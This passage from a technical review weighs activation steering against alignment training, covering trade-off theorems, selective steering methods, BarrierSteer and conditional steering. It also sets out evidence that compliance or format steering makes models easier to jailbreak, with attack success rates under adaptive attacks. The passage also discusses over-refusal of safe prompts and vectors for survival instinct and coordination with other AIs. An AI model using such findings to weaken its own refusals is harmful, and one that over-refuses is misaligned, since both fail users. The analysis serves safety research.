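In symbols,

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻) over the pairs

h′ = h + c · v

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the good and bad texts, h is the activation during use and c is the steering strength. A negative c pushes the behaviour the other way.

The two members of each pair have to differ in a way the model responds to. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) used 128 pairs for each vector. They contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones for the tuned Llama-2-13B-chat. This didn't work for the base model, which complies with both kinds, so they contrasted good and bad answers to harmful requests instead.

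Steering relies on the assumption that the model represents a concept such as honesty as a direction in its activations. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) find good evidence that this holds for some concepts and much weaker evidence that it holds for all. They also explain that side effects are likely because a model seems to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap and pushing along one can disturb others.

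### How benefit and damage grow with strength

Wolf and colleagues worked out how the gain in alignment and the loss of accuracy should depend on steering strength. They score behaviour as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so the score runs from −1 to +1. Their first theorem gives a minimum for this score:

behaviour ≥ tanh(s · c + arctanh B₀)

B₀ is the score without steering, and the slope s depends on how far the vector pushes aligned and misaligned answers apart. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises almost linearly near zero and levels off at 1.

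The second theorem gives a maximum for accuracy on questions unrelated to the behaviour:

accuracy ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · t · (1 − ε) · (1 + k²c²/2)]

P₀ is the accuracy without steering. The noise factor k measures how much steering disturbs the logits of unrelated answers, and ε is the total probability of answers outside the few most likely. The tightness t, between 0 and 1, measures how close the bound is to the true accuracy without steering. Steering raises the logits of some wrong answers and lowers those of others. Because probabilities depend exponentially on logits, the answers whose logits rise gain more probability than the others lose, and the difference grows with the square of the steering strength.

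Suppose the model starts with a behaviour score of −0.5 and an accuracy of 0.9, with s = 1, t = 1, ε = 0 and k = 0.5.

| Strength | Behaviour score, at least | Accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.889 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.857 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.750 |

Increasing steering strength from 0 to 1 raises the behaviour bound by 0.92 and lowers the accuracy bound by 0.011. Increasing it from 2 to 4 raises the behaviour bound by only 0.10 and lowers the accuracy bound by 0.107. Wolf and colleagues conclude that steering is efficient only when it is gentle.

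The trade-off is less clear in the mathematics than in the example. The paper's proof gives half the slope that the theorem states, so reaching a behaviour score of 0.90 would take a strength of 4, where the accuracy bound is 0.75. But the proof also defines t so that it can't exceed 0.5, and at that value the accuracy bound stays above the original 0.9 until the strength passes 2.8. Below that strength, the theorem doesn't imply any loss.

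More importantly, the bound is only an upper limit on accuracy. It can show that strong steering must reduce accuracy. Under gentle steering, the true accuracy could still be far below the limit, so only experiments can show whether gentle steering is safe.

### What the theorems assume

Both theorems assume that the change in the model's last layer is proportional to the steering strength, which Wolf and colleagues found to be roughly true for small strengths. Each theorem also needs an assumption of its own.

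The alignment theorem assumes linear separability, meaning that the change steering makes to the last layer separates every aligned answer from every misaligned one by some minimum margin. If a few unlikely answers fall on the wrong side, a weaker guarantee holds up to a certain steering strength. Beyond that, steering may promote those misaligned answers. If the direction doesn't separate the answers at all, there is no guarantee. Wolf and colleagues tested this on three harmful instructions and found that the average gap between the two groups of answers grew with steering strength, but this doesn't establish the minimum margin that the theorem assumes.

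**Random effect on unrelated answers.** The accuracy theorem assumes that the vector favours right and wrong answers equally often when the question is unrelated to the behaviour. If it consistently favoured wrong answers, accuracy would fall in proportion to the strength even at low strengths, and there would no longer be a range where steering causes little loss of accuracy. This might happen if a vector for harmlessness also suppressed correct answers about poisons in a medical exam. The evidence that the effect is random is fairly good on the questions tested. Changes to the logits of the ten most likely answers followed a bell curve whose width grew in proportion to the strength.

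Even then, the accuracy bound applies to only about half of questions with four possible answers. On the rest, the vector happens to push the correct answer above all the wrong ones or below all of them. Averaged over many questions, very strong steering reduces accuracy on a four-choice test to 25%, the same as guessing.

### Question answering and coding

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-13B, its chat version and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They steered base models towards refusing harmful instructions and rejecting racist statements, and steered tuned models the opposite way. On the Llama 2 models, a steering strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour score from negative to positive in every case.

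They then gave the steered models 100 questions from each of several MMLU subjects, including international law and medical genetics. Accuracy was highest near zero steering strength and fell toward 25% as steering grew stronger, along a curve like the one in the theorem. They describe the loss at a strength of 2.5 as "still not too great". Llama-2-13B-chat showed the same pattern on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. They ran this test with only the harmfulness and racism vectors, at positive and negative strengths.

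The behaviour curves support the theory less than they appear to. For harmful instructions, the model always output its most likely token, so each answer switched from compliance to refusal at a single steering strength. The average curve is smooth because different requests switch at different strengths. A developer who picks a strength from the average will therefore steer some requests too little and others too much.

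Wolf and colleagues also think that fine-tuning preserves helpfulness better than steering does. Fine-tuning takes many small steps on several behaviours at once, while steering takes one large step in a single direction, which disturbs everything else at random. This contradicts the usual argument for leaving the weights alone. But with steering, the developer can change the strength at any moment.

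### Steering only the tokens that need it

One way to reduce the damage is to leave most tokens' activations unchanged. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared three methods in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. All three take their steering direction from the weights of a simple classifier trained on 50 scenarios. Each token's activation has a position ρ along that direction, and the classifier supplies a boundary m between the misaligned and aligned sides.

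- **Uniform steering** adds the same vector to every token, as in the basic formula.
- **Target steering** moves any token below the boundary to a fixed position on the aligned side.
- **Mirror steering** adds 2α(m − ρ) to the position of any token below the boundary, where α is the strength. With α = 1 this reflects the token across the boundary.

Suppose the boundary is at 0. With α = 4, the strength Herbster and colleagues chose for honesty on Llama, mirror steering moves a token from −2 to 14 and another from −0.1 to 0.7. It leaves a token at 1 unchanged.

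The researchers used system prompts to make Llama-3.3-70B misbehave, so that steering had something to correct. The prompts told it to be dishonest about its own mistakes or dismissive of people in distress. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion, and separately for coherence, which covered how fluent and well organised the text was. The researchers also measured MMLU accuracy with the same steering settings.

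| Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Bad prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Uniform | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

Without steering, the model scored 82.2 on MMLU. Mirror steering lowered the score by about 3 points in the honesty setting and almost nothing in the compassion setting, while uniform steering lowered it by about 13 and 7 points respectively. Target steering lowered it by 16 points in the honesty setting. Herbster and colleagues traced this drop to the position of the boundary on Llama. Ordinary text such as exam questions falls on or below it, so the method changed tokens that needed no correction. On a second model, Qwen3.6-27B,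 target steering for honesty lowered the score by only 0.6 points.

The paper's title slightly overstates the results. Honesty steering lowered coherence from 94 or 95 to between 87 and 89, and Herbster and colleagues allowed for this by accepting any setting that kept at least 90% of the original coherence. However, mirror steering towards compassion didn't lower coherence.

Mirror steering also restored the least honesty, so part of its advantage in accuracy may come from aligning the model less. The gap was wider on Qwen, where honesty reached 54 with mirror steering and 80 with uniform steering. A third experiment, on toxic language, gives a fairer comparison because all three methods raised Llama's non-toxicity score by similar amounts, from about 20 to between 79 and 85. Herbster and colleagues then compared each steered model's answers to ordinary requests with the unsteered model's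 answers. A 50% win rate would mean no loss. Uniform steering won 6% of the time at the strength it needed, while mirror steering won 49% to 53% at every strength. The two measurements used slightly different layers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Selective steering does seem to remove most of the damage.

Uniform steering degrades answers more in long conversations. In ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, and coherence declined. Mirror steering kept repetition and coherence stable.

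In a version of the game Among Us, where two impostors lie to the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty because, they argue, neither method measurably reduces capability. But target steering for honesty lowered this same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the rise to 95% may have come from the impostors playing worse, which makes the 80% from mirror steering the safer figure.

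None of this compares steering with alignment training. Herbster and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that are less favourable to steering. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that simple prompts beat steering, and Rowan Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning elicited honesty better. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the difference to their better example pairs and more careful choice of layer. They may be right, but they didn't run prompting or fine-tuning on their own tests.

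### How much time steering takes

Herbster and colleagues timed Llama-3.3-70B on 80 prompts, one at a time, on four H100 graphics cards.

| Method | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|
| No steering | 60.88 |
| Uniform | 60.62 |
| Target | 60.84 |
| Mirror | 61.29 |

The four conditions differ in speed by about 1%, and two of the steered versions were faster than the unsteered model, so the differences are noise. Memory use rose from 141.7 to 142.0 gigabytes. Steering should have little effect on speed, because measuring a token's position in activation space and moving it takes a few tens of thousands of operations at a layer 8,192 numbers wide, while the rest of the model does about 140 billion operations per token.

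Herbster and colleagues did not measure speed when a server processes many requests together, as commercial servers do. The extra arithmetic would still be tiny, so any slowdown would have to come from the serving software. Time per token also doesn't reflect changes in answer length. Strong uniform steering towards compassion lengthened the average answer from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, which would nearly triple the wait. This didn't happen at the strength they recommend.

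### BarrierSteer

Fixed directions are a crude tool if the line between safe and unsafe activations is curved. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, train small neural networks to draw that line, then borrow a technique from robotics that keeps a moving machine inside a safe region. Their method, BarrierSteer, gives each activation h a score b(h), which is negative if the activation looks unsafe. When that happens, the system finds the smallest change to the activation's movement that satisfies

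∇b(h) · u + α · b(h) ≥ 0

Here u is the movement from the previous token's activation to the new one, ∇b(h) is the direction in which the safety score rises fastest, and α sets the strength. In one dimension, suppose the score is −2, the gradient is 1 and α is 0.1. The movement must then be at least 0.2 towards safety. If the activation was about to move by −1, BarrierSteer changes this to 0.2. If it was already going to move by 0.5, BarrierSteer doesn't change it. One correction doesn't have to bring the activation all the way back to the safe side.

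On the small model Qwen2-1.5B, BarrierSteer took 2.40 milliseconds per steered token, while SaP, an earlier method that searches for a safe activation step by step, took 191 milliseconds. BarrierSteer increased the time to generate a whole answer by 12%, from 35.3 to 39.4 seconds, while SaP nearly tripled it. These answers were all to harmful requests, but BarrierSteer also has to check every token of a harmless answer, so some of the delay would remain in ordinary use.

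Tran and colleagues also compare BarrierSteer directly with a training method, Circuit Breaker, which trains a small add-on to the weights that redirects the activations behind harmful answers. Each cell in the table gives the result for the unmodified model, then Circuit Breaker, then BarrierSteer. XSTest here counts how many of 250 safe prompts the model refuses, so lower is better.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | XSTest refusals |
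|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.9 / 70.9 / 71.9 | 74.2 / 73.4 / 73.7 | 28.0 / 34.5 / 32.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 64.7 / 64.6 / 63.1 | 64.2 / 64.9 / 62.6 | 20.4 / 16.3 / 21.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5 / 46.5 / 46.6 | 20.9 / 20.9 / 20.9 | 41.6 / 42.4 / 43.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.7 / 55.6 / 55.7 | 24.9 / 26.7 / 13.0 | 27.6 / 26.5 / 29.4 |

BarrierSteer mostly preserved accuracy, but so did training with Circuit Breaker, so steering had little capability loss to avoid on these tests. BarrierSteer stopped more attacks than Circuit Breaker. It also slightly increased over-refusal on every model, by 0.6 to 4 points.

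The exception is Qwen2-1.5B. Tran and colleagues say BarrierSteer maintains performance on GSM8K, but this model's score fell by almost half. The cause is unclear. Three other steering methods they tested on it scored between 12.4 and 13.1, and BarrierSteer scored 13.0 even at a tenth of the strength. Such different methods would be unlikely to lower the score by nearly the same amount, so the fall may come from something they shared in the test set-up.

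The strength setting matters a great deal. The paper gives a single strength of 0.01 for the main results, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match the ones it reports elsewhere for 0.1. Ministral shows how much depends on this choice:

| Strength, Ministral-8B | MMLU | GSM8K | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 64.7 | 64.2 | 20.4 |
| 0.001 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 15.8 |
| 0.01 | 64.5 | 53.0 | 15.5 |
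| 0.1 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 21.0 |
| 0.2 | 55.8 | 10.3 | 68.3 |
| 1.0 | 43.9 | 5.8 | 57.9 |

Doubling the steering strength from 0.1 to 0.2 eliminated most of the model's mathematical ability and more than tripled its refusals of safe prompts. Qwen reached that point at a lower strength, refusing 60% of safe prompts at 0.1, while Gemma barely changed at 0.2. A developer would therefore have to find the safe range for each model. Results also varied widely between training runs.

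### Acting only on some inputs

If steering damages answers to unrelated requests, the system could switch it off for them. Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Bruce Lee and colleagues published in 2025, adds a fixed vector only when the model's activations match a chosen condition, such as a harmful request.

Steering only the requests that a detector flags as harmful keeps the average loss of accuracy small. If constant steering lowers accuracy by 13 points, and the detector misfires on 2% of harmless requests, the average loss on harmless requests is 0.26 points. But suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the detector catches 90% of those. Out of a million requests, the system would steer 900 harmful ones and 19,980 harmless ones, and miss 100 harmful ones. If the vector makes the model refuse, nearly all of the refusals it triggers would be wrongful. Raising the detector's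 threshold would reduce wrongful refusals, but more harmful requests would get through.

Null-space steering tries to avoid a yes-or-no decision. *AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces the fixed vector with a learned matrix D, so that the activation becomes

h′ = h + c · Dh

Training pushes Dh towards a refusal direction when h comes from a harmful prompt, while a constraint keeps Dh at zero when h comes from a harmless one. The activations that a matrix maps to zero are called its null space. Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the third was always zero for harmless prompts, as in (1, 2, 0), while a harmful prompt gave (1, 2, 3). A matrix that uses only the third number would steer the harmful prompt and leave the harmless one unchanged at any steering strength.

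Sun and colleagues use much the same idea when they remove the parts of a training step that would disturb helpful answers, and it has the same weakness. The guarantee covers only activations like those in the harmless examples. If an unusual but innocent question gave (1, 2, 1), the matrix would push the activation a third of the way towards a refusal. A harmful prompt that gave (1, 2, 0) would not be steered. So the matrix still contains a detector, which can make mistakes.

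How well AlphaSteer works seems to depend on the model. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a rival method that sets the steering strength separately for each token. It compares the two methods on three models, using MMLU to measure lost accuracy. AlphaSteer had the worse trade-off on all three, most clearly on Qwen 2.5 7B. These AlphaSteer results come from the competing team's own implementation, so they may understate what careful tuning could achieve.

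There is little evidence on the detectors themselves. Tran and colleagues built two conditional methods that use BarrierSteer's classifier to decide when to apply a fixed change, but they reported only how many attacks succeeded, not the effect on accuracy or harmless requests. The best measurement of the effect of false detections probably comes from an accident in Herbster and colleagues' work on target steering, where a slightly misplaced boundary lowered the MMLU score by 16 points.

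### Entries for accuracy, speed and upkeep

| Heading | Activation steering, compared with alignment training |
|---|---|
| Capability | Mixed. At the chosen strengths, uniform steering cost Llama-3.3-70B 7 to 13 points of MMLU, and selective steering 0 to 16; stronger steering cost more. BarrierSteer did about as well as Circuit Breaker's training on three of four models, but GSM8K fell by half on the fourth. |
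| Overhead and latency | Close to zero for simple vectors with one request at a time; unknown for batched serving. About 12% more time for BarrierSteer on a small model. |
| Over-refusal | Similar to Circuit Breaker: 0.6 to 4 points above the unmodified model for BarrierSteer at well-chosen strengths, but above 60% of safe prompts on two models when the strength was too high. Conditional steering adds a wrongful refusal whenever its detector misfires on a harmless request. |
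| Brittleness | Higher. The best layer was about a third of the way through Llama-3.3-70B and halfway through Qwen3.6-27B, and small changes in strength or layer can ruin the results. |
| Set-up cost | Low for simple vectors: 50 to 128 pairs of examples and a search over layers and strengths for each model. BarrierSteer needs about 2.75 million labelled activations and 17 to 70 minutes of computing per model, similar to the time for Circuit Breaker. |

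## Steering internal activations: the effect on jailbreak resistance

Developers can steer a model for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, they might steer a model that already refuses harmful requests so that it refuses fewer harmless ones or sticks to a file format. Steering like this adds almost no delay and can leave test scores nearly unchanged, but several studies from 2026 found that it also makes models easier to jailbreak.

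### Fewer refusals and valid JSON

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three chat models for two harmless purposes. The attackers in their tests could send prompts and read answers but couldn't see or change the steering.

The first vector was meant to make models more compliant. Xiong and colleagues attached short refusing and complying openings to 100 harmless instructions and found the direction along which the activations differed. The second was meant to make models answer in JSON, a format other software can read. It came from 400 requests, each with and without an instruction to use JSON.

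They then sent the models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, first as written and then through CoP, an adaptive attack that revises its prompts based on the model's answers.

| Model and steering | Refusals of harmless prompts | Valid JSON | Attack success, direct requests | Attack success, CoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, unsteered | 9% | 61% | 0% | 77% |
| Steered to comply | 6% | – | 16% | 94.25% |
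| Steered to JSON | – | 74% | 11.5% | 88.75% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unsteered | 2% | 63% | 2% | 71% |
| Steered to comply | 0% | – | 38.5% | 81.25% |
| Steered to JSON | – | 69% | 20% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-7B-it, unsteered | 18% | 69% | 3.25% | 71% |
| Steered to comply | 1% | – | 25.5% | 93.5% |
| Steered to JSON | – | 81% | 15.5% | 90.25% |

Both vectors reduced refusals of harmless prompts, but their side effects on safety varied a lot. Gemma refused 17 fewer of every 100 harmless prompts. Llama 3 had refused only 2 in 100 to begin with, and with its vector it fulfilled more than a third of direct harmful requests.

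CoP already succeeded at least 71% of the time without steering, so its success rates had little room to rise. The change looks larger when measured by failed attacks, which fell from 23% to less than 6% on Llama 2 after compliance steering. The paper's text gives success rates of up to 99%, but the highest figure in its tables is 94.25%. Two other adaptive attacks on Llama 2 also succeeded more often after compliance steering, with success rates rising from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%. Each test used only 50 requests, so these are increases of five and seven requests.

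The compliance result isn't very surprising. That vector is meant to suppress refusal, and nothing in its harmless examples limits the effect to harmless requests. The JSON result is more worrying, because the vector has no obvious connection to safety, but it is also less certain. On a second set of harmful prompts, JSON steering lowered refusals by 2 to 15 points according to one classifier and by 3 to 5 according to another. The two classifiers put the unsteered Llama 3's refusal rate at 25% and 86%, so at least one of them is badly wrong. Xiong and colleagues also don't report an attack success rate for an unsteered model asked for JSON, so some of the damage may come from the format rather than the steering.

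### Why harmless steering might weaken refusal

Xiong and colleagues propose that steering makes harmful requests look more like harmless ones inside the model. They found that a simple linear classifier could separate the two kinds of request by their activations. Suppose the model refuses when a score w · h is high enough, where h is the activation and w is the direction that indicates harm. Adding a steering vector v at strength α changes the score to

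w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

If v points partly away from w, adding v lowers every request's harmfulness score by the same amount. For example, if the model refuses anything above 0.5, it refuses both a direct harmful request that scores 0.8 and a disguised one that scores 0.6. If v lowers both scores by 0.2, the model still refuses the direct request, now at 0.6, but answers the disguised one, now at 0.4.

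The other part of the explanation is that the first few tokens of an aligned model's response largely determine whether it refuses. A vector that makes "I cannot" a less likely opening can therefore change the whole answer.

The evidence for both parts is suggestive. Xiong and colleagues compared the token probabilities of steered and unsteered models and found the largest differences at the start of the answer, especially for harmful requests. But the compliance vector came from examples with different openings, and a JSON answer also has to open differently, so steering would probably have changed the start of the answer whether or not it displaced a refusal.

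Xiong and colleagues plotted Llama 3's activations in two dimensions and drew a line between harmful and harmless requests to show how steering shifted the activations. Compliance steering moved 60.8% of the harmful requests across the line, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. Such plots distort distances, and they treat this one only as an illustration. The two shares are also nearly equal, although direct requests succeeded almost twice as often with compliance steering (38.5%) as with JSON steering (20%).

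### Nine behaviours and the refusal direction

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on more vectors in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. (They are not the Li and colleagues who built CARDS.) They steered Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Their nine vectors covered sycophancy, openness, hallucination, self-awareness, survival instinct, accepting correction, preferring immediate rewards, coordinating with other AIs and opposing LGBTQ rights.

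On 100 harmful requests, steering alone usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points, but some vectors changed it by more than 30 when combined with either of two simple attacks. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models easier to jailbreak, while steering against LGBTQ rights or towards coordination with other AIs made them harder to jailbreak. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect.

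The directions of these behaviours' steering vectors mostly explain the pattern, while the behaviours' meanings don't. Li and colleagues estimated each model's refusal direction by subtracting its average activation for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones. They then measured each steering vector's cosine similarity to this direction, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Under one of the attacks, similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on five of the six models. The exception was the smallest Qwen model, which did follow the pattern under the other attack. Nine vectors per model is a small sample, but the result was largely consistent across the three conditions.

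A small overlap can have a large effect on attack success. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the fitted line implies that a vector with a similarity of −0.1 raises attack success by about 19 points more per unit of strength than a vector with no overlap. On Llama-2-7B, the difference is about 4 points.

Vectors that strengthen refusal can also cause over-refusal. The vector against LGBTQ rights made the Qwen models more resistant to jailbreaks, but it also sharply increased their refusals of harmless prompts.

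Li and colleagues then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. This shrank the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Overlap with that one direction therefore causes some of the effect, but most of it must have another source. A model may have several refusal directions, or later layers may recreate the part that was removed.

### Accuracy can hold while resistance falls

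Li and colleagues checked whether steering had simply broken the models by measuring their scores on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. They did this for three of the nine vectors, steering in both directions, and describe both scores as virtually unchanged.

| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, steered | TriviaQA, unsteered | TriviaQA, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.6 | 66.5–67.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
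| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 32.6–33.6 |
| Llama 7B | 59.6 | 51.1–56.0 | 47.0 | 43.3–46.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 46.1 | 42.9–58.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 78.2 | 75.0–78.4 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 81.1–81.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 |

The table supports this less well than the description suggests. Llama lost 3.6 to 8.5 points on MMLU under every vector, which is a real capability loss. Qwen 7B changed most, but its score rose, by 12.3 points. Its unsteered score is also suspiciously low, since *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) measured about 70% on fine-tuned versions of the same model. Steering may just have changed how often it answered in the expected format. Gemma scored below the 25% that guessing would give. Each of the four Qwen models had exactly the same TriviaQA score under every vector, which is hard to believe if the steering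 was active during that test. The remaining evidence is the MMLU scores of the other three Qwen models, which moved by about 3 points at most.

Better evidence comes from Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, who used five steering methods to reduce over-refusal in four models. They took a precaution that Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector lacked, and designed the steering to preserve refusals of harmful requests. These are the results for one method, partial orthogonalization, on Llama-3.1-8B:

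| Measure | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but alarming requests answered (OR-Bench) | 43% | 100% |
| MMLU | 55% | 54% |
| GSM8K | 45% | 47% |
| Safe answers to direct harmful requests | 97% | 94% |
| Safe answers to the same kind of request under jailbreaks | 55% | 30% |

Steering reduced the share of safe answers under jailbreaks in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points. A developer who ran only the first four tests would miss this and conclude that steering had fixed over-refusal without side effects. Accuracy mostly held, though one method badly damaged Qwen-7B. Goyal and Daumé also found that jailbreaks move the activations of harmful requests close to those of harmless ones. The activations of direct harmful requests are further away, which would explain why the same steering hardly affects those requests.

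This is also a problem for conditional steering, because a detector that limits compliance steering to harmless requests would probably misclassify some jailbreaks as harmless.

Safety can also improve while capability scores barely change. To stop a model from learning an unwanted trait, Tang and colleagues added a vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as they changed the vector's strength. When the trait was hallucination, attack success on HarmBench fell by 39 to 85 points. Much of that fall probably reversed damage from the fine-tuning data, which had left one model fulfilling 91% of harmful requests.

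### Repairing the vector

Xiong and colleagues added safety examples to the data behind the compliance vector. They paired 50 harmless instructions with complying openings and 50 harmful ones with refusals. With the resulting vector, Llama 3 complied with 5% of direct harmful requests, compared with 36% with the original vector and 4% without steering. Under CoP, the rates were 76% with the new vector, 93% with the original and 73% without steering.

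This is promising, but Llama 3 is a poor test. The unsteered model refused only 2% of harmless prompts and the repaired one refused 1%, so there was hardly any benefit to preserve. Gemma, with an 18% benefit at stake, would have been a better choice. The CoP rates also seem unstable, since the original vector's rate was 81.25% in the main experiment and 93% in this one. Goyal and Daumé's methods used similar safety examples or constraints, which mostly protected refusals of direct requests but not resistance to jailbreaks.

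Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, had more success by searching for the harmful part of each vector instead of assuming that it lies along the refusal direction. Their method learns a direction r and removes it from the vector:

v* = v − r(r · v)

The search selects the r that best restores refusals of harmful requests while limiting changes to the intended behaviour and any increase in refusals of harmless requests. The tests covered vectors for accepting correction, power-seeking and self-awareness under seven conditions, six of them attacks. The table gives the average attack success rates.

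| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept 88% to 113% of the intended effect on average, and the refusal rate on harmless prompts was at most 3.2 points higher than the unsteered model's. The repair also worked against three attacks that the search had not used. So the loss of resistance isn't inevitable, at least for these behaviours. A compliance vector may be harder to repair, because it is only meant to reduce refusal.

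To set up the repair, the developer needs harmful prompts and a fresh search for each vector. Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers treat every vector as a software patch and repeat the safety tests, including adaptive attacks, before release whenever the vector, its strength or its layer changes.

### Newer and larger models

Most of these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024 with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Results from Llama 2 and the first Gemma are weak evidence of how a current model with much more safety training would behave.

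The few tests on other models don't suggest the problem goes away. When Xiong and colleagues applied compliance steering to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model from 2025, the success rate rose from 0% to 6% for direct requests and from 62% to 84% for CoP. The test used only 50 requests, but CoP's rise from 31 successes to 42 is unlikely to be chance. Larger size didn't protect Qwen2.5 models either. Under one of Li and colleagues' attacks, steering changed the success rate by an average of 3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 18 for the 32-billion one. Under the other attack, the 14-billion model changed most.

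### Whether harmless fine-tuning does less damage

To reduce needless refusals, a developer might fine-tune the model on harmless examples instead of steering it, but this also weakens safety. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that one pass through Alpaca, a standard set of harmless instructions, raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Steering the same Llama model raised its rate from 0% to 16% with the compliance vector and to 11.5% with the JSON vector. The steering tests used different harmful requests and judges, so the close match is partly luck, but steering doesn't look worse than fine-tuning.

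Later studies of fine-tuning found patterns similar to those in the steering studies. *TamperBench* (2026), a comparison of 21 models, found that harmless fine-tuning made models more harmful with little loss of capability, so capability tests miss the damage from training too. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data did fairly modest damage, but more when it taught a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse, which is also the aim of compliance steering. Format matters in training as well. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) found that the harmless examples most damaging to safety were often lists, bullet points or maths questions. Training on 100 of the most damaging examples made a model go along with over 70% of harmful requests, compared with under 20% after training on randomly chosen examples.

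Two studies compare steering and fine-tuning on the same model, with opposite results. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B to detect when someone was steering it. This harmless training raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% without any steering. Steering the original model with a vector designed to produce harmful compliance raised the rate to only 13% at the highest strength tested.

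In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and turned the resulting change in activations into a steering vector. Adding this vector to the original model produced coherent harmful answers more often than the fine-tuning did. But they added it at three times its natural size, which makes the comparison unfair to fine-tuning. The training data was also harmful to begin with.

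None of these studies compares jailbreak resistance after steering and fine-tuning the same model for the same harmless purpose with equal benefit. Until one does, the best guess is that the two methods do similar damage. That is enough to reject the idea that leaving the weights unchanged preserves a model's safety. Fine-tuning also has its own repairs. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes one, SafeLoRA, which projects risky weight changes onto the directions that distinguish an aligned model from its unaligned version, much as Li and Kasneci's method edits a steering vector.

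### Entries for jailbreak resistance and scope

| Heading | Activation steering, compared with fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance | Depends on the vector. Steering for compliance or JSON raised CoP's success rate by 8.5 to 22.5 points on the three main models, and harmless fine-tuning seems to do similar damage. Steering built for safety can do better than training: BarrierSteer stopped more attacks than Circuit Breaker. |
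| Scope | Narrow. Vectors designed to preserve refusals mostly did so for direct requests but not for disguised ones, and the same behaviour can affect safety differently in different models. Li and Kasneci's repair held against attacks it had not seen, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. |

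## Rewriting the prompt or the answer with a second model

Rewriting needs only text, while steering needs a model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models rarely provide. A second, usually smaller language model edits either the user's request before the main model reads it or the main model's answer before the user reads it. Unlike a classifier, which can only pass or block text, a rewriter has to improve the text it receives, so its own ability matters a great deal.

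### Restating the request

People often write vague prompts and get poor answers as a result. In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model called BPO to rewrite prompts before they are answered. They collected about 14,000 prompts, each with one answer that people or GPT-4 had preferred and one they had rejected. ChatGPT compared the two answers and revised the prompt to elicit answers like the preferred one. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat to turn the original prompts into the revised ones.

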